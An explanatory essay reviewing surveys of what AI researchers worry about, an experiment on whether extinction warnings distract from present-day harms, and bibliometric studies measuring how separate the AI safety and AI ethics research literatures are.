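In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 4,260 usable responses. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words, whereas most earlier surveys had asked researchers to make predictions.

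The team received 3,718 answers. After an experiment with automatic sorting failed, they sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories for each answer. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, who did most of the sorting, gives the full results. These are some of them:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
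| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

About 126 researchers mentioned existential risk and about 167 mentioned bias. More mentioned hype than mentioned either of these. Most were thinking of what people would do with AI, although few of those who wrote about "misuse" explained who would misuse it or how.

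O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure for existential risk a "corrective" to the AI safety community's priorities. The size of the correction depends on how one groups the answers. Alignment and control is also a central concern of AI safety, and the full list has separate categories for advanced AI (2.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding these three to existential risk gives 10.4 percent, about the same as malicious use. On the ethics side, bias, privacy, inequality and power concentration add up to 16.2 percent. Both sums are upper limits, because one answer can belong to several categories. One could just as easily split malicious use into fraud, weapons and propaganda, and it would then no longer be the largest category.

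Karanam found that similar shares of people in universities and industry worried about existential risk. She takes this as a sign that the idea has spread beyond a niche in Silicon Valley, though it remains the chief concern of only a minority.

As is usual with e-mail surveys, few of the people invited took part. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3 percent of those invited finished it. Respondents had to read English, and 81 percent of them were men. The sample is also broad and includes scientists who only apply AI and social scientists who study it.

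Researchers and the British public agreed on more than the team had expected. From a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed mainly over the benefits. Only 9 percent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public in an official 2023 survey. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later.

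### A median of 5 percent

The best-known number in the debate, a 5 percent chance of "extremely bad" results such as human extinction, comes from a different survey. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered a $50 reward, and 2,778 people responded, 15 percent of those it reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The survey asked how good or bad it would be for humanity, in the long run, if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 5 percent figure is the median answer, so half of the respondents gave that chance or a higher one.

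Each participant also received one of three questions that were more directly about extinction:

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

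The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. People asked about extinction from losing control of AI (second row) gave higher answers than people asked about extinction from AI for any reason, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. With samples of this size, chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

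Grace and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, citing a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of other rare events as examples. In the later journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare their result with other surveys. Researchers questioned in 2019 gave a median of 2 percent for extremely bad outcomes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while people with a record of accurate forecasting put it at 0.38 percent. The 5 percent figure is therefore good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

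Researchers' opinions also changed less than press coverage did. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Over the same period, the mean probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the median stayed at 5 percent.

### Why both results can be true

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to destroy humanity, while the UCL team asked which worry came top. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity and a 95 percent chance that it will fill the internet with fake videos may well tell the UCL team about the videos. If every researcher answered this way, AI Impacts would report a median of 5 percent and the UCL team would report that nobody put existential risk first.

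The AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern. Participants rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. About 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 percent thought the same of the manipulation of public opinion. When the scenarios are ranked by how many people chose "extreme concern", AI that worsens injustice through bias comes sixth, and a powerful AI that causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong comes seventh. So neither community's best-known concern is at the top of either survey.

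Most researchers evidently don't rank their worries by expected deaths. A 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which would put it far ahead of fake videos. Some researchers may not trust a number they came up with for a questionnaire, and others may worry more about what they can already see. In the AI Impacts survey, 54 percent of respondents said the problem of machines doing exactly what people ask for, instead of what they want, was very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

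Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. In 2023, half of those asked saw a list of examples of such research that included methods to find and reduce bias, while the other half saw the list without that example. Including it made no measurable difference to the answers. A safety advocate can't fairly cite the 70 percent as support for work on extinction alone, because the survey's definition covered almost any research meant to reduce the risks of AI.

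Each survey has drawn criticism that reflects the wider dispute. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts series comes from an organisation focused on existential risk, and that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they could see the future. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell complained that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, and suspected that those who answered were more junior or especially keen to be heard.

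The journal version addresses part of this. Most groups responded at similar rates, and senior researchers gave much the same probability of disaster as junior ones. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views about it. Still, the views of the 85 percent who did not respond are unknown. Virginia Dignum, the AI ethicist who had debated Häggström, was the journal editor responsible for the paper.

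The UCL team also takes a position, recommending that policymakers work on risks the public already cares about instead of speculating about future ones. A question that allows only one worry suits that recommendation, since it does not count people who rank a danger second or third. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024 but had not yet published the results when it wrote the *FAQ* on its methods.

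### Tools, agents and a panel of 272

Researchers may disagree partly because they picture AI differently. The 111 AI experts in a smaller survey fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that machines with almost any goal would seek resources.

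The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas, but a survey taken at a single moment can't show why. A safety advocate could conclude that better teaching would persuade them. It is at least as plausible that people read about a danger because they already find it credible. Readers of the ethics literature might find most machine learning researchers equally unfamiliar with the competing definitions of fairness.

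Committed members of the safety community estimate the risk to be much higher than AI researchers in general do. In February 2026, 59 people at a gathering linked to effective altruism gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Reporters can find support for saying that "AI experts" expect doom or that they dismiss it, depending on which group they cite.

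Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to get beyond first impressions. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The 272 participants considered 24 risks. When each of them chose the three that concerned them most for the next five years, the most popular were:

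- weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 percent chose
- the centralisation of power, 23.5 percent
- disinformation and influence, 22.1 percent
- the loss of a shared sense of reality, 21.6 percent
- dangerous capabilities in AI systems themselves, 21.6 percent

If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent. The leading risk got only about twice that, so the experts still did not agree after discussion. The list also includes concerns from both communities. Critics of the technology companies have long warned about concentrated power, and safety researchers test models for dangerous capabilities.

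In the study's most alarming result, the experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. But "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a financial crash that killed nobody could qualify. These figures therefore aren't comparable to the 5 percent for extinction. Many of the participants also co-authored the paper, which suggests that the panel consisted of people already engaged with AI risk rather than a cross-section of the field.

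The participants agreed more about who would be harmed and who should act. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave governments and the makers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for preventing harm. Gebru and her co-authors had made a similar point about companies' responsibility in their reply to the pause letter.

### An experiment on distraction

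Researchers can hold several worries at once, but newspaper readers might forget about biased software after reading about human extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

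The participants fell into four groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Participants then rated various risks. In the first experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each harm. That question seemed to combine likelihood and impact, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each harm was and how large its impact would be. The third experiment asked all three questions.

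The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
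| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines became more inclined to think AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If anything, they also became slightly more worried about immediate harms, as one would expect if alarm about one danger of a technology spreads to its other dangers. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

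One result favours the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This could be a contrast effect, since a biased hiring program may look less serious next to human extinction. The result was clearly significant before the adjustment for multiple tests, but narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none of the effects existed, three or four unadjusted tests would be expected to come out significant by chance.

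The fall did not reappear in the third, larger experiment, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The replication was not exact, because it had no British participants and people rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Running the same test again in Britain could check whether the earlier result holds there.

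These experiments are the best direct evidence on whether existential warnings reduce public concern about present-day harms, and they suggest that the warnings don't. But they measured how people responded just after reading five short items, and someone who reads such stories every week for a year might respond differently. Participants could also give every risk the highest rating, so the experiments can't show whether warnings about extinction displace other concerns from front pages, grant budgets or legislative timetables, where room is limited.

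### Followers, grants and laws

In late 2023, a writer who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the safety side looked for evidence outside the laboratory that concern about extinction was taking attention or resources from AI ethics. The risk of extinction from AI had become a major news story that spring, so any losses might have begun to appear by autumn.

Google searches showed little sign of them. The writer tracked 14 topics, including "algorithmic bias", Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute, and searches for 11 of them were higher after the spring than before. That is weak evidence, because interest in everything to do with AI was growing. A statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI gave mixed results. When searches about existential risk rose, searches for Emily Bender and for Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose too. Searches for "copyright" and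 "AI ethics" fell slightly, and the effect on the other ten topics was too small to distinguish from zero. The writer noted copyright as an exception but did not mention the small fall for "AI ethics".

Critics of existential-risk talk also gained Twitter followers more quickly during those months, with sudden jumps for Bender and Meredith Whittaker. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because reporters covering the extinction statement needed someone to disagree with it, and readers may have looked up Bender or Whittaker as a result. Attention to people who criticise doomsday warnings is partly attention to the warnings themselves, and it may not help anyone who wants to publicise a faulty benefits algorithm.

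Foundations were still funding AI ethics organisations. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three years in 2021. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after an earlier grant of $570,000 over five. In November ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. But foundations often take many months to decide, so some of these grants may reflect choices made before the spring. It is also unknown what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction.

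As evidence that worry about catastrophe had not crowded out other concerns in law, the writer cited Biden's executive order, which Buolamwini called "quite comprehensive", and bills in Congress on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The writer accepted the Bletchley summit as some evidence of crowding out, since three of its four discussions of risk had some connection to catastrophe, but thought an international meeting might reasonably concentrate on dangers that cross borders. Because introducing a bill takes little effort, a better test would compare how many hours legislators and their staff spent on each subject before and after the spring of 2023.

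A similar test is possible with the newspaper articles that Allaham and colleagues collected, which run from more than a year before the pause letter to 18 months after it. Someone could check whether stories about discrimination became rarer in the weeks when extinction was in the headlines. Allaham and colleagues compared countries and outlets instead.

The writer eventually decided that arguing over whether one AI risk distracts from another was a distraction, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. The surveys make that doubtful, since many AI researchers accept a chance of extinction that safety advocates would consider intolerable and still name something else as their greatest worry. Two ministers who both believed the 5 percent figure could easily disagree about how many of a summit's four round tables to devote to extinction risk.

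## How separate the two research literatures are, 2018–2026

A questionnaire can show what researchers worry about, but not whether they work with people who have different worries. Two studies looked for the answer in published papers. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in a study first released in December 2025 and published in conference proceedings in July 2026. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (March 2026, revised October 2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how papers in each field treat the other.

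Both teams want the fields to work together, and both published their data, so a sceptic can redo the sums.

### Sorting papers by keyword

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three, including FAccT and AIES, specialise in ethics, fairness or security. They first kept papers containing at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", or one of 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of the remaining papers and discard those mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

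Next they scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is mixed. They scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
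| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

Fewer than one paper in ten is mixed, but just over half of authors with two or more papers are, compared with 9 percent of those with a single paper. Either researchers tend to move between the subjects over their careers, or they pick up stray keywords, since a single keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed.

Feng and Kirkley (2020), in *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Collaboration Networks*, studied more than 2,000 researchers who work on AI in education and found that the field's breadth came more from individuals with varied experience than from collaborations between different kinds of specialist. If the same is true of AI safety and ethics, a study of collaborations will miss much of the exchange between the two fields.

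### Homophily and its baseline

For their map, Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1 percent of the links join people in the same group, a share known as homophily.

That sounds very high, but some of it would arise by chance. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025), a survey of such measures, warns that the raw share depends heavily on how large the groups are. If 95 percent of authors worked in one field, more than 90 percent of random pairs would match. Here the two pure groups are close in size, so random pairing within them gives:

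(1,233/2,236)² + (1,003/2,236)² ≈ 0.51

Counting the 2,328 mixed authors as a third group lowers the baseline:

(1,233/4,564)² + (1,003/4,564)² + (2,328/4,564)² ≈ 0.38

A standard correction rescales the result so that 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation. *Measuring the Graph Concordance of Locally Dependent Observations* (2015) gives it as:

(H − w)/(1 − w)

Here H is the observed share and w is the share expected by chance. The corrected homophily is about 0.66 with a baseline of 51 percent and about 0.73 with a baseline of 38 percent. The right baseline depends on what happened to the mixed authors, and another oddity in the results helps to settle that.

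The oddity is that the total is higher than either of its parts. Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, yet 83.1 percent overall, and an average can't exceed everything it averages. The explanation is that a link between the fields counts once in the total but appears in both of the group figures. Suppose there are 1,000 links, of which 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 cross between the fields. Then:

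- overall: (469 + 362)/1,000 = 83.1 percent
- safety: 469/(469 + 169) = 73.5 percent
- ethics: 362/(362 + 169) = 68.2 percent

All three published figures can be reproduced exactly, but an individual researcher would get a different impression than any of them suggests. About 85 percent of safety authors' collaborations are with other safety authors, and about 81 percent of ethics authors' collaborations are with other ethics authors.

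The figures add up only with two groups, so the mixed authors can't be a third. They can't have been left out either, although Roytburg and Miller suggest this by describing the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field. Under their definitions, any joint paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would contain at least one keyword, which would make one of them mixed. Without mixed authors there would be no links between the fields, but 17 percent of links cross. Most likely the calculation put each mixed author on whichever side supplied more of their keywords. The link counts imply that 55 percent of the link ends belong to safety authors, which again gives a baseline of about 51 percent, so 0.66 is the better of the two corrected figures.

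### Labels that come from the joint papers

Even 0.66 is probably too high, because authors get their labels partly from the papers they wrote together. Imagine that nobody cares about fields and that a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Two people have each written three papers, one of them jointly, and each person belongs to the field of most of their papers. Say the joint paper is about safety. Each author then needs only one more safety paper out of two, which happens three times in four. The chance that they end up in the same field is:

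(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625

So 62.5 percent of such pairs would match instead of 50 percent, although neither person had any preference for working within a field.

Roytburg and Miller tested their results against two null models, which are artificial networks that show what chance alone would produce. The first kept every link and randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels. The second kept the number of links each author had but rewired them at random. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the real network had significantly more homophily than either, which rules out chance as the explanation. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of joint papers, because both models break the connection between an author's label and the papers it came from. A stricter test would shuffle the labels among the papers and then recalculate the authors' labels.

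Large teams add to the problem. A paper with four authors creates six links, while one with 40 creates 780, and most of those 40 people will share a label because they share the paper. *What holds AI safety together* reduced the weight of each link as the number of authors on a paper grew, so that large teams would not dominate the network. *Combinatorial Characterizations and Impossibilities for Higher-order Homophily* (2021) calculates baselines for whole groups instead of pairs, which would suit long author lists better.

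Roytburg and Miller also built a second network of papers, linking any two that share an author. Each paper's label comes only from its own text, which removes the circularity. Homophily falls to 71.2 percent against a baseline of about 50, or roughly 0.4 after correction. This measure is slightly different because it shows how far people stick to one subject from one paper to the next. They mostly do, but much less strictly than the headline figure suggests.

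### Keywords and missing preprints

In a test on 225 papers that the team had sorted by hand, the keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but also wrongly labeled 41 percent of unrelated papers as safety and 56 percent as ethics. The team used a language model to filter out these false positives, and human readers agreed with more than 90 percent of a sample of its decisions. The team used the model only to choose which papers to keep, and still relied on the keywords to classify each paper as pure or mixed.

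Labeling errors can make the two fields look more or less separate than they are. "Explainability" is on the safety list, though AI ethics researchers have long studied whether a rejected loan applicant gets a useful explanation. Random errors make the groups look less separate, but papers with few keywords look purer than they are. If a paper belongs equally to both fields and has only two keywords, each equally likely to come from either list, both will come from the same list half the time and the paper will count as pure.

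The safety list also includes "out-of-distribution", "testing" and "validation", which are common engineering terms. Someone who studies image recognition in fog could count as a safety author without having heard of longtermism. The study therefore measures how far apart two sets of topics are, which is only a rough guide to how far apart the two communities are.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they aren't peer-reviewed and many later appear at conferences, so they would be counted twice. They acknowledge that they also left out journals, workshops and company reports. Much of what each community writes for itself appears in these places, and including it would probably increase the measured separation. Including the notable joint work that is also missing would probably reduce it, and nobody has checked which effect is larger. *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language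 Models*, a 2021 preprint that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, is one example of such joint work. It lists as authors both Abeba Birhane, who criticised AI ethics papers for their shallow treatment of marginalised groups, and Geoffrey Irving, who now leads the alignment organisation Resolution.

### The few who connect the fields

Roytburg and Miller also claim that a small number of people connect the two fields. They looked at chains of co-authors: if Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ben connects Ana to Chloe. For each pair of safety and ethics authors who could be connected this way, they found the shortest chain and recorded who was in the middle. The 1 percent of authors with the most collaborators were on 58.0 percent of these chains, and the top 5 percent were on 88.1 percent. In their abstract, they write that 5 percent of "papers" account for more than 85 percent of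 the bridges, but their detailed results are about authors.

These figures are much less remarkable beside the null models:

| Share of shortest paths between the fields | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1 percent of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5 percent of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

If the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, the top 5 percent would still be on 86.4 percent of the paths. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have co-written with many others, rather than from the division between safety and ethics. *What holds AI safety together* describes the same pattern within a single field. Fewer than 10 percent of authors in that field had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60 percent of the quarter who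 were most often on the paths between others.

Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors from the network, and by this measure the connection between safety and ethics is no more fragile than chance would make it. With 100 authors removed, the share of paths through the top 1 percent fell to zero, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of extreme fragility. But the top 1 percent is only about 46 people, who were presumably among the 100, and the share also fell to zero in both null models, one with shuffled labels and the other with rewired links. With 200 removed, the share of paths through the top 5 percent fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired links.

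The share of authors who can reach each other is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics author pairs are connected, a real but modest gap from the 21.5 percent expected if field labels were assigned at random. The figure is 23.6 percent for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics researcher is slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from elsewhere in AI ethics. Ethics authors seem to work in many small circles. At seven steps, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across fields is no longer statistically significant.

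### Four ways to treat the other field

People can argue with a field, or learn from it, without writing papers with anyone in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore looked at what papers do with the other side's ideas. They assembled 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and a language model scored each one from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions and priorities. Integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four combinations:

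- **Disengagement** (both low): the paper ignores the other field or mentions it in passing.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence** (low engagement, high integration): the paper takes up the other field's concerns alongside its own without discussing that field's positions.
- **Critical bridging** (both high): the paper discusses the other field's positions and works on a problem that the two share.
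- **Radical confrontation** (high engagement, low integration): the paper rejects the other field's way of seeing the problem.

The full text of 19 papers was unavailable, and the rest divided as follows:

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | about 96% | about 95% | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
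| Radical confrontation | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

The 32 confrontations are fewer than one might have expected after years of open letters and arguments on Twitter. Most of the hostility between the communities evidently takes place outside their research papers, which nearly always address a problem in the researchers' own field.

Disengaged authors often know that the other field exists. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40 percent of the safety papers refer to it, usually without discussing its arguments. A paper can use the other field's methods and still count as disengaged. For example, an ethics paper on how companies train chatbots on human feedback, a technique from safety research, gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses what safety researchers think.

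Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing, with 26 papers against 6. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5 percent of ethics papers and 0.9 percent of safety papers reject its framing. Häggström had the same impression from reading the debate. Some of the ethics papers argue that fears about losing control of AI assume systems that work far better than the ones companies sell. Others argue that these fears distract from present harms.

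This could mean that safety researchers are more tolerant, or that they don't consider AI ethics important enough to rebut. It could also result from the choice of sources. Ethics scholars publish criticism of other fields as scholarship, as Gebru and Torres did with their journal article attacking the TESCREAL ideologies. Safety researchers tend to post their criticism on LessWrong or X, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that their data leave out such sites.

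The safety half of the collection is also broad. It includes work from OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as from MIRI and Redwood Research. One example is a 2022 paper on robots that have to touch things safely, a topic that gives no reason to discuss racial bias or human extinction. Papers like that raise the rate of disengagement but aren't evidence about the dispute between the two fields. The study also excludes "sociotechnical AI safety", an approach that brings social science into safety research, because the meaning of the term is still unclear. This may have removed some of the papers most likely to connect the two fields.

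### Problems the fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared what the two fields study. Only the ethics papers used words connected with racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition, or the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision. Methods that let affected people take part in design were almost entirely absent from the safety papers. Words for catastrophic risk and for backdoors hidden in models appeared only in the safety papers. Those papers also contained most of the concerns that outsiders might tamper with an agent's reward signal or that AI agents might collude, most of the work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, and the attempts to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence arrives.

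Some harms that are prominent in public debate get little attention even from AI ethics researchers, who count them as part of their field. Under the ethics headings, the annotations record bias in automated decisions 843 times and the abuse of crowdworkers and data labellers 16 times.

The list of shared problems is longer than the quarrel would suggest:

| Shared problem | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
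|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can explain | Can the person affected understand and contest a decision? | Can engineers see, monitor and control what a model is doing? |
| Badly specified systems | Where do people and machines misunderstand each other? | Does the system pursue what its designers meant? |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Do tests measure fair outcomes? | Do tests reveal dangerous abilities or weak performance? |
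| Weak governance | Who is liable? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Undisclosed training data | Did anyone consent, and is the material legal? | What has the model memorised, and will it cope with new cases? |
| Conditions that change after training | Does a fair system stay fair? | Does performance collapse? |
| Malicious use | Who suffers from deepfakes and impersonation? | How do attackers get past safeguards? |

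The shared rows cover broad topics, and two people can both care about "governance" while wanting opposite laws. On open-weight models, which anyone can download, ethics papers mostly discuss accountability and safety papers mostly discuss misuse. But on benchmarks, both literatures make nearly the same complaint. An ethics paper argues that many tests never define what they claim to measure. A safety paper finds that probes meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may only detect whether the sentence contains a "not".

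The fields engage with each other most directly on value alignment. Moral reasoning and how to find out what people value are the subject of 18 of the 59 bridging papers and 10 of the 32 confrontational ones, about 31 percent of each group, compared with 10 percent of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, in which a system learns from people's judgements what to aim for, shows a similar pattern. The bridging papers typically start from a safety technique of this kind and discuss whose values the machine should learn. The confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target.

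Technical work on robustness, meaning whether a system copes with attacks and unfamiliar data, rarely connects the two fields. About a fifth of disengaged papers deal with it, but none of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers do. People who write about the other field tend to discuss values and laws instead. They also mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged authors do, but less often contribute a method for reducing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that neither of these last two differences is statistically significant on its own.

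### A language model as the reader

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to score more than 3,500 papers because doing so by hand would take months. They then scored 272 of the papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and a random 100 of those it had labeled disengaged.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Two readers who put nearly everything in the same category will often agree by luck, so kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

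κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is corrected in the same way as homophily. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was initially mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever its scores differed from theirs, and changed their own scores when they thought the model was right. Kappa rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, and the final number of papers in the rare modes was 163.

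Reading the model's reasons was sensible if the aim was to classify each paper correctly, since a model that has processed all 30 pages may quote a passage that a tired human missed. But it makes the later figures a poor test of the model, because a fluent explanation can persuade a reader who was right the first time, and agreement will rise whether or not the model is correct. Only the first figures are independent. A third person who had seen neither set of scores could have settled the disagreements.

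The main result would hold even if the model had made a fair number of mistakes. Even if all 100 spot checks had confirmed its verdict of disengagement, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent, or about 100 overlooked papers among the 3,373. Disengagement would then fall from 95.4 to about 92.5 percent. The counts of the rare modes are less reliable, because another 100 papers would increase their total by more than half. With only six confrontational safety papers, a few changed verdicts would also change the fourfold difference between the fields.

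Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, analysed the 163 papers in more detail, but nobody independently checked its work. In its analysis, when these papers discussed a particular risk or remedy, they endorsed it in 71 percent of cases, accepted it with conditions in 26 percent and rejected it in 1.4 percent. If these figures are right, even authors who attack the other field object to few of its specific concerns.

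### Specialists mostly work with specialists

Neither study compares its results with other fields, so it is hard to say whether 83 or 95 percent is unusual. Few papers on computer vision discuss the priorities of speech researchers, yet the two groups are not usually described as divided.

Research on other subjects suggests that separation is normal. Zhou and Karaman (2025), in *Networks of the Future*, studied 2,860 authors who write about teams of humans and AI systems, a topic that should attract people from a mix of fields. They estimate that two authors were 70 times more likely to collaborate if they worked in the same subject area, and 967 times more likely if they worked at the same institution. Obermeier and Brauckmann (2010), in *Interdisciplinary patterns of a university*, found that collaboration within University College Dublin nearly doubled in a decade, almost entirely because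 people wrote more with colleagues in their own school. However, Xie, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Feature analysis of multidisciplinary scientific collaboration patterns based on PNAS*, examined 52,803 papers in a leading general science journal and concluded that a considerable fraction of authors did interdisciplinary work, including many with few collaborators.

The estimate for institutions matters here because AI ethics and AI safety researchers tend to have different employers and funders. People who work in the same building may write together because they happen to meet. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) separates the links that people form by preference from those that opportunity makes likely, and also allows for the tendency to work with a collaborator's collaborators. Roytburg and Miller did not separate preference from opportunity. They conclude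 that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual because the fields share so many themes. That may be right, but their network would look the same if researchers stayed apart because they were trained in different methods, such as proving theorems and interviewing people.

The gap may also be closing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to represent each paper's meaning as a list of numbers, and found that the two sets of papers have grown more alike over the years. Safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper more than the reverse. Some of the change may be only in style, because AI writing tools tend to make all scientific prose sound the same.

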